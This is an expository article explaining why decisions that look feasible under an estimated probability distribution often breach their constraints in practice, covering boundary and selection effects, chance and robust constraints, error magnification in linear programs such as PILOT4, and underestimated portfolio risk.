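# Why actions that look feasible under a learned distribution violate constraints in deployment

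## What does it mean for an action to be feasible under a learned distribution?

Constrained decision-making under uncertainty means choosing an action that achieves as much as possible while keeping some cost, harm or risk within a limit, when the consequences depend partly on chance. A reservoir operator who wants to sell water but must not flood the valley faces this problem, as does a fund manager with a cap on losses. Operations researchers have worked on such problems since the 1950s. Versions with a sequence of decisions are studied in control engineering and in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns what to do by trial and error.

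In practice, decision-makers mostly have to estimate probabilities from data, although textbooks usually assume the probabilities are known. The *true distribution* gives the actual probabilities of the outcomes when someone carries out an action, and the *learned distribution* is an estimate of it fitted to data. An action is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint under the true distribution, and *apparently feasible* if it does so under the learned distribution. A decision-maker who has only data can check only apparent feasibility.

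### The decision problem

In its simplest form the problem reads:

maximise v(x) subject to E[c(x, ξ)] ≤ b

Here x is the action, v(x) is its value, ξ stands for all the random quantities, c(x, ξ) is the cost of action x for a given ξ, and b is the limit. E denotes the average over the true distribution of ξ. If the decision-maker knows that distribution, the average cost depends only on x, and the task is a deterministic optimisation.

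For example, a plant might choose how many units x to produce each month. Each unit emits a varying amount of a pollutant, with a true mean of 1 kilogram and a standard deviation of 0.5 kilograms. A regulator limits expected monthly emissions to 100 kilograms. Profit rises with output, so the plant wants x as large as the limit allows. Expected emissions are 1 × x kilograms, so the plant produces 100 units.

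Now suppose the plant's operators do not know the mean, so they estimate it by averaging measurements of 25 units. The typical error of such an average (its standard error) is 0.5/√25 = 0.1, so an estimate of 0.9 would not be surprising. If the operators treat 0.9 as the true mean, they solve 0.9x = 100 and produce 111 units. They expect to emit 100 kilograms, but the plant emits 111 on average, 11% over the limit, even though their arithmetic is correct. The 111 units are the *plug-in decision*, the action that is best when the learned distribution is treated as true.

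If the 25 units had averaged 1.1, the plant would have stopped at 90 and given up ten units of permitted output. The feasible set runs from 0 to 100 regardless of the measurements. The apparently feasible set runs from 0 to 100 divided by the estimate, so its upper end varies randomly with the sample. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) describes the general case, in which the analyst replaces the unknown expectation with a sample average, and an action that satisfies the new constraint may be "mistakeably infeasible" for the original one.

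The error does harm here because the constraint is *active*, meaning that the chosen action meets it exactly. If the plant could sell only 80 units a month, it would never produce more than 80, and no estimate, however bad, could make it exceed the limit. Lam and Qian (2019), in *Validating Optimization with Uncertain Constraints*, make this point and add that nobody knows before solving the problem whether the solution will be on the boundary.

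Environmental agencies do the same kind of calculation, but with industry averages. EPA's *Introduction* (2024) to AP-42, the US Environmental Protection Agency's collection of emission factors, estimates a plant's emissions by multiplying its activity by an average emission rate and subtracting what the control equipment removes. The agency advises against using those averages as permit limits for single plants, because about half of the plants would then be in breach. Plants differ, sometimes by a factor of five or more, so even an industry average with no sampling error would be wrong for most of them. In the example above, the 25 measurements come from the plant itself, and their only problem is that there are too few of them.

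### Limits on averages, on odds and on every outcome

The regulator in the example limits only average emissions, which is lenient. If the plant knows the true mean and produces exactly 100 units, and the units' emissions are independent, the monthly total has a mean of 100 kilograms and a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 = 5 kilograms. The total exceeds 100 kilograms in about half of all months, yet the plant is in full compliance. This kind of *expected-cost constraint* suits costs that add up over the years, with good months offsetting bad ones. It is less suitable when one bad month can poison a river.

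*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small example to show how lenient a limit on expected damage can be. An agent can go left any number of times, each time earning one unit of reward and doing one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If expected damage may not exceed 5, the best *policy* (a rule that says which action to take in each situation) goes left with probability 5/6 at every turn. Damage then averages 5, but it is zero in a sixth of the runs and more than 5 in about a third. If damage may not exceed 5 in any run, the agent can go left five times and then stop, earning the same average reward.

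A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a breach. The regulator might require that the probability of the monthly total exceeding 100 kilograms be at most 5%. If we treat the total as normally distributed, the plant needs x + 1.645 × 0.5√x ≤ 100, and the largest whole number that satisfies this is 92. To reduce breaches from every other month to one month in twenty, the plant must make eight fewer units.

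The idea came from the oil business. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, were scheduling the production of heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. Charnes and Cooper (1959) named the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that they first modelled the problem as a game against nature, but the "clairvoyant malevolence" this ascribed to nature did not seem to fit the weather. The company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, also had a policy of meeting all demand, which was impossible in some winters, so it needed a rule that would hold almost all the time.

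Chance constraints limit how often a breach occurs but ignore its size, so a month at 101 kilograms counts the same as a month at 300. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares them with models that include the later corrective action in the decision, and judges chance constraints seriously deficient as a modelling technique. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) argue that it is not obvious what a 95% guarantee is worth to someone who takes a risk only once. Somebody who plays a lottery every week for decades can rely on the law of large numbers, but each person plays the "pension fund lottery" once. This objection applies less to the plant, which faces its limit every month.

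A *hard constraint* allows no breach at all. The plant's production limit then depends only on the most that a single unit could ever emit, and the mean and standard deviation no longer matter. If that maximum is 2.5 kilograms, the plant may produce 40 units. If there is no maximum, it may produce none. A hard constraint can be absurdly conservative, as *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) shows with a contrived problem. The goal is to minimize x, which must be at least a million in one case out of a million and at least zero in the rest. The hard constraint forces x up to a million, while a chance constraint that permits a risk above one in a million lets x be zero.

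Data alone cannot establish that an action meets a hard constraint, since 25 readings below 2 kilograms do not prove that the next one will also be below 2 kilograms. In robust optimisation, the approach of Ben-Tal and colleagues, the decision-maker therefore specifies a set of possible circumstances in advance. The action must meet the constraint in every circumstance in the set, and the decision-maker takes no responsibility for what happens outside it.

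The three types overlap. If the cost is 1 when the bad event happens and 0 when it does not, the expected cost is the probability of the event, so a chance constraint is a special case of the formula at the start. The match is looser for sequential decisions, because their costs usually add up over steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations and how they relate. One of them, the joint chance constraint, caps the probability that a system enters an unsafe state at any point in a run. That probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a cap on the expected number can serve as a stricter substitute.

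*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost on this fact. For a run of 50 steps and a tolerance of 5%, each unsafe step has a cost of 0.999 and each safe step a cost of -0.001, so the total for a run is the number of unsafe steps minus 0.05. Keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the chance of any unsafe step at or below 5%, provided that late steps count as much as early ones. The converse does not hold. If a robot becomes unsafe in one run out of a hundred and then stays unsafe for 20 steps, its chance of any unsafe step is 1%, well within the tolerance, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2, four times the limit of 0.05.

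### The two probabilities

Suppose a consultant tells the plant's manager that a production plan is "95% safe". This could mean that under the plan, emissions stay below 100 kilograms in 95% of months. It could also mean that for 95% of the samples the plant might have drawn, the consultant's method would produce a plan that meets the regulator's requirement. The first probability is over outcomes under a fixed plan, while the second is over the data used to choose the plan. People often confuse the two, partly because both tend to be stated as 95%.

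The plant's calculated risk can be far from its true risk, even if it knows the standard deviation and only has to estimate the mean from 25 units, as before. Under the 5% chance constraint, an estimate of 0.9 leads it to plan 101 units, with a calculated risk of about 3.5% of exceeding the limit in a given month (one more unit would take the figure past 5%). The true risk is about 58%. With an estimate of 1.1, it plans 84 units and will almost never exceed the limit. The true risk therefore depends on which 25 units the plant happened to measure.

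Calafiore and Campi call the first quantity the probability of violation of an action, and note that the optimal action is itself a random variable when it depends on a random sample. A full guarantee therefore needs two numbers. Hong, Huang and Lam (2017), in *Learning-based Robust Optimization*, nest one probability inside the other. Adapted to the safety of an action, the requirement reads:

P_data( P(the outcome is safe, given the action) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − β

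The inner probability concerns what happens after the decision, and ε is the tolerated risk of a bad outcome. The outer probability concerns the data, and β is the tolerated risk that the data led to an action that breaks the inner requirement. Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* gives an example. If 1,650 points are drawn at random from an unknown distribution on a plane, the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all also contains at least 99% of the distribution, with a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵. Here ε is 0.01 and β is about 10⁻⁵. Industrial statisticians have long used the same two quantities. ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data* sets out procedures for constructing intervals that contain at least a specified proportion of a population with a specified confidence level.

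An expected-cost constraint has no ε, but the probability over the data remains. In the original version of the example, the plan is infeasible whenever the estimate falls below 1, which happens in about half of all samples. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that keeps the expected cost of every policy it tries below a limit, with high probability over the randomness of learning. They point out that this does not guarantee a cost below the limit in every run.

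The two risks also call for different remedies. Measuring 2,500 units instead of 25 would reduce the standard error to 0.01 and bring the plan close to the right one, but only a lower output would protect against ordinary month-to-month variation. Once the sample has been collected, the plan is either feasible or not. The confidence 1 − β describes how reliably the method produces feasible plans across samples, so it doesn't settle whether this particular plan is feasible.

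### Allowing for the error

A decision-maker who wants β to be small has to tighten the constraint to allow for estimation error. The amount of tightening is called a *safety margin*. If the plant aims for 90 kilograms instead of 100, an estimate of 0.9 gives 0.9x = 90, so output is exactly 100 units. Engineers do something similar, for estimation error and other reasons, when they make the bars of a railway bridge 30 to 50% thicker than the calculation requires, a practice that Ben-Tal and colleagues cite with approval.

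Another way to get the same result is to use a *confidence set*, which is a set of distributions, built from the data, that contains the true one with a stated probability. The decision-maker accepts only actions that respect the limit under every distribution in the set, so an accepted action is feasible whenever the set contains the true distribution. For example, with an estimate of 0.9, the plant might consider every mean between 0.7 and 1.1, plan for 1.1, and produce 90 units.

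In that case the plant would have been safe at 100, and it loses ten units a month by being cautious. Lam and Qian describe the general trade-off, in which a procedure that removes much of the feasible region will almost surely return an action that is feasible but poor. The margin needed depends on the data and on how many actions the optimiser can choose from.

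## Why does the best-looking action break its constraint so often?

A plug-in decision can break its constraint through a *boundary effect* or a *selection effect*. The boundary effect arises because maximising value under a limit tends to push the action right up to that limit, where even a tiny estimation error can put it on the wrong side. The selection effect arises because the action that looks best among many tends to be one whose estimate makes it look better than it is. More data makes boundary violations smaller but no rarer, whereas it can remove the selection effect almost entirely.

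### The boundary effect

Lam and Qian point out that if the constraint is active at the best feasible action, roughly half of all samples lead to an infeasible plug-in decision.

To see why, let c(x) be the true average cost of action x, and ĉ(x) its estimate. If the plug-in decision x̂ uses up the whole apparent allowance, then ĉ(x̂) = b, and the amount by which x̂ exceeds the limit is

c(x̂) − b = c(x̂) − ĉ(x̂)

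The violation is as large as the underestimate. If the estimate is too low as often as it is too high, half of all plug-in decisions are infeasible.

The plant from the earlier example has a true mean of 1 kilogram per unit and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows what happens as the plant's operators measure more units, assuming for now that they can produce fractions of a unit.

| Units measured | Standard error of the mean (kg) | Samples that lead to an infeasible plan | Median excess over the 100 kg limit in those cases |
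|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 50% | 7.2 kg |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.7 kg |
| 250,000 | 0.001 | 50% | 0.07 kg |

A hundred times more data makes the typical violation ten times smaller but does not change how often violations happen. The estimates cluster more closely around 1, but half of them are still below it.

If harm grows with the excess, 0.07 kilograms does little harm. A violation that small matters more when the law sets a sharp threshold, as in the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Applied to a machine-learning classifier, the rule requires that minority groups receive the favourable prediction at least 80% as often as the majority group. A company that tunes its classifier to exactly 80% on a huge dataset is as likely to be below the threshold as one that does so on a modest dataset.

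Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove a general version of the result in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*. They assume, among other things, that value and cost vary smoothly with the action, that there is a single best action, and that loosening the constraint would allow a better one. Under these conditions, √n × (c(x̂) − b) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero as the sample size n grows. Because the mean is zero, the probability of a violation tends to one half. The size of the violation shrinks like 1/√n.

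They also tested this on the Adult dataset, a collection of census records, by training models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The constraint was that the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than that could differ by at most a tolerance set between 1 and 5 percentage points. Over 100 repetitions, models trained to satisfy this constraint on the training data broke it on new data about half the time.

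The figure of one half holds for large samples, and it requires more than an unbiased estimate, because an estimate can be right on average and still be too low most of the time. Suppose one unit in a hundred emits 100 kilograms and the others emit nothing. The mean is still 1 kilogram, but 78% of samples of 25 units contain no emitting unit, and the operators would then see no reason to limit output. Rare, large values of the constrained quantity can thus push the frequency of violations well above one half.

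Errors on the cautious side can also do more harm than the plant example suggests. Sun (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, considers a welfare programme with a fixed budget that admits everyone below some income threshold. Suppose people in one income band cost the programme nothing, and the people below the band use up the budget exactly. The best threshold is then the top of the band, since admitting everyone in it is free. If the sample slightly overstates the cost of the people below the band, the budget appears to run out too early and the plug-in rule excludes the entire band. If the sample understates that cost, the rule sets the threshold above the band and overspends. More data reduces the overspending, but not the benefit lost when the rule excludes the band.

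Sun also ran a simulation with data from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, a lottery for access to Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. It treats 10,135 participants as the whole population and draws 500 samples of that size. For each sample, the plug-in rule picks the income thresholds, which may vary with the number of children, that give the largest health gain in that sample at no more than the current cost. The share of infeasible choices is 35.4% in the paper's table of results but 19.4% in its text. Both are below one half, even though the best feasible rule comes within 60 cents per enrollee of the cost limit. This may be partly because the thresholds move in jumps, so the chosen rule usually leaves some of the budget unspent.

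### Several constraints at once

Suppose a company runs five plants, each with its own permit and sample. Each plant complies with probability one half, so all five comply with probability 1/2⁵, or about 3%. Xue and colleagues show that the probability of satisfying all active constraints falls exponentially as their number grows.

Correlation between the errors changes the chance that all five plants comply. If the plants share some of their data and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, all five comply one time in six. If the errors are identical, the chance returns to one half. Negative correlation lowers the chance. If two constraints have exactly opposite errors, an error that makes one look looser makes the other look tighter, and the company almost never satisfies both.

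The calculation also assumes that the company can adjust each plant separately. Suppose instead that a single plant makes one product, and that five pollutants each limit its output to exactly 100 units. The operators estimate the maximum output for each pollutant and must stay within the lowest estimate. They exceed 100 units only if all five estimates are too high, which happens 3% of the time if the errors are independent. Five equally tight constraints therefore make a violation rare when they all limit the same quantity, even though a violation somewhere is almost certain when each limits a different one.

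### The selection effect

The selection effect is easiest to see without a constraint. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

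When a decision-maker chooses the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is on average at least as high as the option's true value. To prove this, let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ its unbiased estimate. Call the truly best option m and the chosen option k. Vₖ is at least Vₘ in every sample, so the average of Vₖ is at least the average of Vₘ, which is μₘ. No option is worth more than μₘ, so the average of Vₖ is at least the average of μₖ. If the decision-maker sometimes picks an inferior option, the average of Vₖ is strictly higher.

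The disappointment grows with the number of options, though slowly. For options of equal true value, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, put it at 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and 1.74 with fifteen. With thirty it is around 2, according to a textbook passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper had 0.22 and zero.)

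Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also tried to measure the effect in practice, using 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, mostly to the lowest bidder. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final bills $27.65 billion. They attribute 67% of the $2.77 billion overrun to selection and 24% to a general tendency to bid too low, with the rest unexplained. The uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals of 49% to 82% for selection and 0% to 45% for the general bias. They separate the two effects by using 131 contracts that had a single bidder, and therefore no selection, and by assuming that true costs are spread out in the same way as bids.

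Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse does not mean the decision-maker chose badly. The option with the highest estimate may well be the best one available, even though the forecast of its value is too high. But when there is a constraint on cost, underestimating an action's cost may lead the decision-maker to choose an action that is not permitted.

Kim and Jang (2026) extend the curse to constraints in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*. For example, a maintenance planner picks the schedule with the best predicted outcome among those estimated to fit a budget of crew-hours. Even if every estimate of crew-hours is unbiased, a schedule is more likely to pass this test when the planner has underestimated its hours, so the chosen schedule takes more hours on average than estimated.

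Suppose twenty actions each exceed the limit by one standard error of their estimated cost, and the errors are independent. Each action looks feasible if its estimate is more than one standard error too low, which happens 16% of the time. The probability that none of the twenty looks feasible is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, so at least one does about 97% of the time. If all twenty are worth more than any feasible action, the decision-maker will choose an infeasible one about 97% of the time. That assumption is often reasonable, because people mostly set limits where exceeding them would be worth more.

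More data helps because it shrinks the standard error without changing how far each action exceeds the limit. With four times as much data, each action exceeds the limit by two standard errors, and the chance that at least one looks feasible falls to 37%. With nine times as much, the chance is below 3%. But searching over more actions can cancel this gain. With four times the data but 150 such actions, the chance is back at 97%.

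The effect also requires errors that differ between actions. The plant's operators use one estimated mean for every output level, so the estimated emissions are too low at all levels or too high at all levels, and comparing more levels does not make a favourable error more likely. In *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026), however, a computer search generates 1,000 candidate solutions and tests them on the same million scenarios. The best-looking candidate is the most likely to have been favoured by the sampled scenarios, so the paper corrects that candidate's measured feasibility for the number of comparisons. Similarly, a learned model of the constraint can be accurate on randomly drawn data but wrong about the chosen action, because, as *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) points out, that action is not a random draw.

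Xue and colleagues arrive at one half and not more, even though their decision-maker also chooses from many actions, because in a smooth problem with plenty of data the plug-in decision lies close to the truly best action. Neighbouring actions there have almost the same error, so choosing the best-looking one adds little bias. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, note that the optimistic bias in the estimated objective is typically of order 1/n, while random error is of order 1/√n. A hundred times more data thus cuts the bias to a hundredth but the random error only to a tenth. The chosen action can still easily look better than it is, and Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the probability of this does not vanish as the sample grows.

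### The Bayesian reply

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust high estimates downwards before choosing. The decision-maker starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how the true values are spread, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimates. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance σ², and an unbiased estimate v has an error variance of τ². The average true value given the estimate, called the posterior mean, is then

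(τ² × m + σ² × v) / (σ² + τ²)

The noisier the estimate, the closer the result is to m. If σ and τ are equal, it lies halfway between m and v.

If the prior is correct, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the disappointment on average. The posterior mean already accounts for all the estimates, and these fully determine the choice, so knowing that an option ranked first adds no information about its value. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that the expected gap between the chosen option's true value and its posterior mean is zero for every possible set of estimates.

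The adjustment can also change which option wins if some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and that label is almost exact. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels are very noisy, and the highest is 60. Someone who takes the labels at face value picks the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of about 50.

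The remedy is less effective with a constraint. Suppose mean emissions per unit are normally distributed across plants, with a mean of 1 kilogram and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the operators know this. Their measurement error is also 0.1, so an estimate of 0.9 becomes a posterior mean of 0.95, and they plan 105 units instead of 111. But the posterior is symmetric around 0.95, so there is a one-half probability that the plant's true mean is higher and the plan exceeds the limit. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of 0.1, which makes the violations smaller but just as frequent.

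A Bayesian could answer that the plan meets the limit as well as anyone can judge, because expected emissions, averaged over everything the operators do not know, are exactly 100 kilograms. This is a good answer if the regulator cares about the combined emissions of many plants on one river, where overruns at some plants offset shortfalls at others. But if each plant has its own river, the regulator will want every plant to comply with high probability, so the operators must add a safety margin by planning for a mean well above 0.95.

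Posterior means make violations rarer in the example with twenty actions, provided the prior is roughly right. In units of standard errors above the limit, each action's true cost is 1. If the prior has a mean and standard deviation of 1, the posterior mean is the average of the estimate and 1. An action then passes only if its estimate is at least one standard error below the limit, and the chance that any of the twenty passes falls from 97% to 37%.

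If the prior is instead centred on −1, perhaps because similar actions were comfortably safe in the past, an action passes even if its estimate is up to one standard error above the limit. Each action then passes half the time, and at least one of the twenty practically always passes. A decision-maker with this prior would do better to ignore it. One of Muehlhauser's commenters remarked that it is not obvious which prior to use. The choice matters a great deal with a constraint, because a prior that is too optimistic makes violations more likely.

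### When the effects are weak

The boundary effect doesn't occur if the best action has slack, as with the plant that can sell only 80 units. Sun shows that if the best eligibility rule has slack, leaving some of the budget unspent, a decision-maker can add a safety margin that shrinks as data accumulate, and eventually get a rule that is very likely to be feasible and about as good as the best.

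The selection effect can occur even when the best feasible action is well within the limit, because more valuable actions may lie just beyond it, like the twenty above. The effect is weaker when there are few such actions, or when they exceed the limit by a lot compared with the noise. If someone proposes a single action before seeing the data, and it exceeds the limit by one standard error, it passes the test 16% of the time, whereas at least one of the twenty passes 97% of the time.

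Gaps between the available actions also reduce the boundary effect. If the plant can make only whole units, it plans 101 only if its estimate is about 0.99 or lower. This happens in 46% of samples with 25 measurements, in 16% with 2,500, and almost never with 250,000. But operators who want more value have a reason to close such gaps. If they can adjust output by tenths of a unit, the share of infeasible plans with 250,000 measurements rises to 16%.

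## How can a small estimation error cause a large violation?

In the original plant example, the violation is about as large as the estimation error. It can be far larger when the constrained quantity is a small difference between two large ones. Suppose a plant generates 10,000 kilograms of a pollutant each month and is permitted to release 100. If its scrubber removes 99% of the pollutant, as estimated, the plant just meets the limit. If the scrubber actually removes 98.9%, 110 kilograms escape. An error of about 0.1% in the amount removed therefore causes a 10% violation.

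In general, suppose the net amount is A − B, and the true B is smaller than the estimate by a fraction ε. The net amount then rises by εB, which as a share of the net amount is

ε × B / (A − B)

The magnification is B/(A − B). For the scrubber it is 9,900/100, or 99, and it grows without limit as A and B get closer.

An ordinary optimisation does not discourage actions that need two huge quantities to offset each other. The constraint applies only to the net amount, so these actions appear as good as ones that reach the same net amount directly.

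### Constraint 372

The best-known example comes from a *linear program*, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the decision variables. PILOT4 is a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, and it belongs to NETLIB, a library of test problems. Ben-Tal and colleagues examine its constraint number 372, which requires a certain weighted sum to be at least 23.387. The optimal solution meets this constraint exactly. Eight of the variables in the sum are not zero, and multiplying each by its coefficient gives these contributions:

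| Variable | Coefficient | Value in the optimal solution | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | 1 | 104,958.3 | +104,958.3 |
| 827 | −8.598819 | 6,240.5 | −53,660.8 |
| 870 | −1.712592 | 14,250.0 | −24,404.4 |
| 871 | −0.401597 | 25,910.0 | −10,405.4 |
| 828 | −1.88789 | 3,624.6 | −6,842.9 |
| 849 | −0.031883 | 174,397.0 | −5,560.3 |
| 826 | −15.79081 | 255.6 | −4,036.3 |
| 829 | −1.362417 | 18.2 | −24.8 |
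| Total | | | 23.4 |

Coefficients like 8.598819 usually describe technical processes or demand forecasts, which are rarely known to seven digits. Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore assume these coefficients are accurate to 0.1%. They treat the coefficient of 1 as exact because it probably reflects the structure of the problem.

The negative contributions add up to 104,935 in magnitude. If each is really 0.1% larger in magnitude, the sum falls by 105, from 23 to about −82. The solution then misses the requirement by about 450% of the right-hand side. The relative error is magnified by a factor of 104,935/23.387, or nearly 4,500. To keep the worst-case violation below 1% of the right-hand side, the modellers would have to know the coefficients to about two parts in a million.

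All seven errors are unlikely to point the same way, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew them independently and uniformly between −0.1% and 0.1%. In 1,000 draws, half violated the constraint and 18% violated it by more than 150%. They report a mean violation of 125%, which is consistent with averaging only the draws that violated the constraint. The average over all draws is about half as large.

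Violations occur half the time because of the boundary effect, and they are large because of cancellation. With these random errors, the sum has a standard deviation of 35, or 150% of the right-hand side. Variable 827 accounts for 78% of the variance, so measuring its coefficient exactly would reduce the standard deviation to 16.

Imprecise execution causes the same kind of violation as imprecise data. The solver sets variable 880 to 104,958.3199274139. An operator who delivers 0.1% less misses the requirement by 105, even if every coefficient is right.

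A shortfall of 105 units sounds worse when reported as 450% than as 0.1% of the total flow. The more relevant figure depends on whether anyone can make up the difference. The violation is a nuisance if the units can come from a stockpile, but the plan may be impossible to carry out if the constraint keeps a physical system in balance.

### How common is this?

To see whether PILOT4 was unusual, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 NETLIB problems in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. They solved each problem as given, then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked the original solution against the altered constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In six of these the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%. The 210,000%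 violation must have occurred in a constraint other than 372, where errors of 0.01% can produce a violation of at most 45%.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had to guess which coefficients were uncertain. According to Ben-Tal and colleagues, they treated a coefficient as exact if it appeared in an equality constraint or was a simple fraction with a denominator of at most 100. Some of the coefficients they treated as uncertain may also be exact, and some of the simple fractions may be rounded guesses. Violations stayed below 50% in the other 77 problems, so severe magnification affects a minority of these problems, but you can't identify the affected ones from the optimal value alone.

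An antenna design shows how small errors can cause large violations. The antenna has 40 concentric rings, and the designer chooses how strongly to amplify each one. The combined response must be between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as weak as possible in most others. On paper, the best design has an unwanted response of at most 0.018. Ben-Tal and colleagues simulated 100 antennas whose amplifications were off by up to 0.1%. The strongest unwanted response ranged from 97 to 536, and the wanted response missed its permitted range by as much as 1,338. Errors of 0.1% can add up to that much only if the magnitudes of the rings' separate contributions total more than 1.3 million. On paper, these contributions cancel to leave a response of about 1.

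### A portfolio with a risk limit

Investors use cancellation deliberately when they hedge. *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (Bouchaud and Potters, 2009) gives the standard example of buying Coca-Cola shares and selling Pepsi shares, which leaves a position whose value hardly moves as long as the two prices move together. Suppose each share has a *volatility* (the standard deviation of its return) of 20%, and the investor estimates their correlation at 0.99. The variance of the combined position is then 2 × 0.2² × (1 − 0.99) = 0.0008, so its volatility is 2.8%. If the correlation is really 0.98, the variance is twice as large and the volatility is 4%.

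With 50 assets there are 1,225 correlations to estimate, and an optimiser searches all combinations of the assets for those whose fluctuations appear to cancel best. This is the Markowitz problem, posed in 1952, of choosing how much to invest in each asset to get a required expected return with the least variance. In its simplest version, the investor ignores returns and looks for the *minimum-variance portfolio*. In practice, the investor estimates the variances and correlations from n past periods and treats the estimates as true.

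El Karoui (2010), in *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs*, explains the danger with p uncorrelated assets, each with a variance of 1. Every portfolio whose squared weights sum to 1 also has a variance of 1, so choosing among them cannot reduce the variance. But the selection effect now operates over an unlimited number of portfolios, and in a sample of n observations the best of them appears to have a variance of only about (1 − √(p/n))². With 50 assets and 100 observations, that is 0.09.

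The estimated variance of the minimum-variance portfolio is, on average, roughly 1 − p/n times the lowest true variance of any portfolio. This portfolio can be viewed as one asset plus a hedge made of the other p − 1. The optimiser chooses the p − 1 hedge ratios that minimise the portfolio's fluctuations over the n past periods. Those periods contain n − 1 independent deviations from the average return, and fitting each ratio uses up one of them, just as fitting a straight line to two points leaves no error, so n − p remain. If returns are normally distributed and independent over time, the estimated variance therefore averages (n − p)/(n − 1) times the true minimum, which is 50/99 in the example. With as many assets as observations, the optimiser can find a portfolio that did not fluctuate at all in the sample, so its estimated risk is zero.

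Kan and Smith (2007), in *The Distribution of the Sample Minimum-Variance Frontier*, derive the same result for any sample size larger than the number of assets. Their factor is (n − p)/n, which is exactly one half here. It differs from El Karoui's because they divide by n when estimating variances, while El Karoui divides by n − 1.

This factor accounts for only half of the problem, because it compares the estimate with the best possible portfolio, which the investor does not hold. The hedge ratios partly fit noise, so the chosen portfolio is riskier than the best one. Basak, Jagannathan and Ma (2004), in *Assessing the Risk in Sample Minimum Risk Portfolios*, prove that on average the estimated variance is below the true minimum, which is below the variance the investor experiences. For p = 50 assets and n = 100 normally distributed observations, the realised variance averages (n − 2)/(n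 − p − 1) = 98/49 = 2 times the true minimum. The estimate is about half the minimum, so the realised variance is about four times the estimate.

Bouchaud and Potters put the two parts together for large portfolios:

estimated volatility ≈ (1 − p/n) × realised volatility

For variances the factor is (1 − p/n)², as *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) also finds. With p/n = 0.5, an estimated volatility of 10% corresponds to a real volatility of about 20%. The table applies the formula to other cases.

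| Assets (p) | Observations (n) | p/n | Realised volatility when the estimate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 10.1% |
| 500 | 2,500 (ten years of daily returns) | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 250 (one year of daily returns) | 0.4 | 16.7% |
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 90 | 100 | 0.9 | 100% |

Suppose a fund may not exceed a volatility of 10%, and its minimum-variance portfolio of 50 assets has an estimated volatility of exactly 10%, based on 100 observations of returns. The fund will break its limit almost every time. With normal returns, the estimate is as high as the true minimum in fewer than one sample in 10,000, and the chosen portfolio's true volatility can't be below that minimum. The previous section's result, which would suggest an even chance of a violation, doesn't apply because it lets the sample grow while the number of decision variables stays fixed. Here there are half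 as many assets as observations, and the estimate's downward bias is much larger than its random error.

With real returns, the estimate can understate risk by more than the formula above predicts. Basak and colleagues used about 750 daily returns to build portfolios of 200 large US stocks that track the S&P 500 index as closely as possible. The estimated standard deviation of the gap between portfolio and index was 0.94%, but the realised one was 1.46%. The formula would have predicted 1.28%, and the usual statistical correction, which removes only the bias relative to the true minimum, gives 1.10%.

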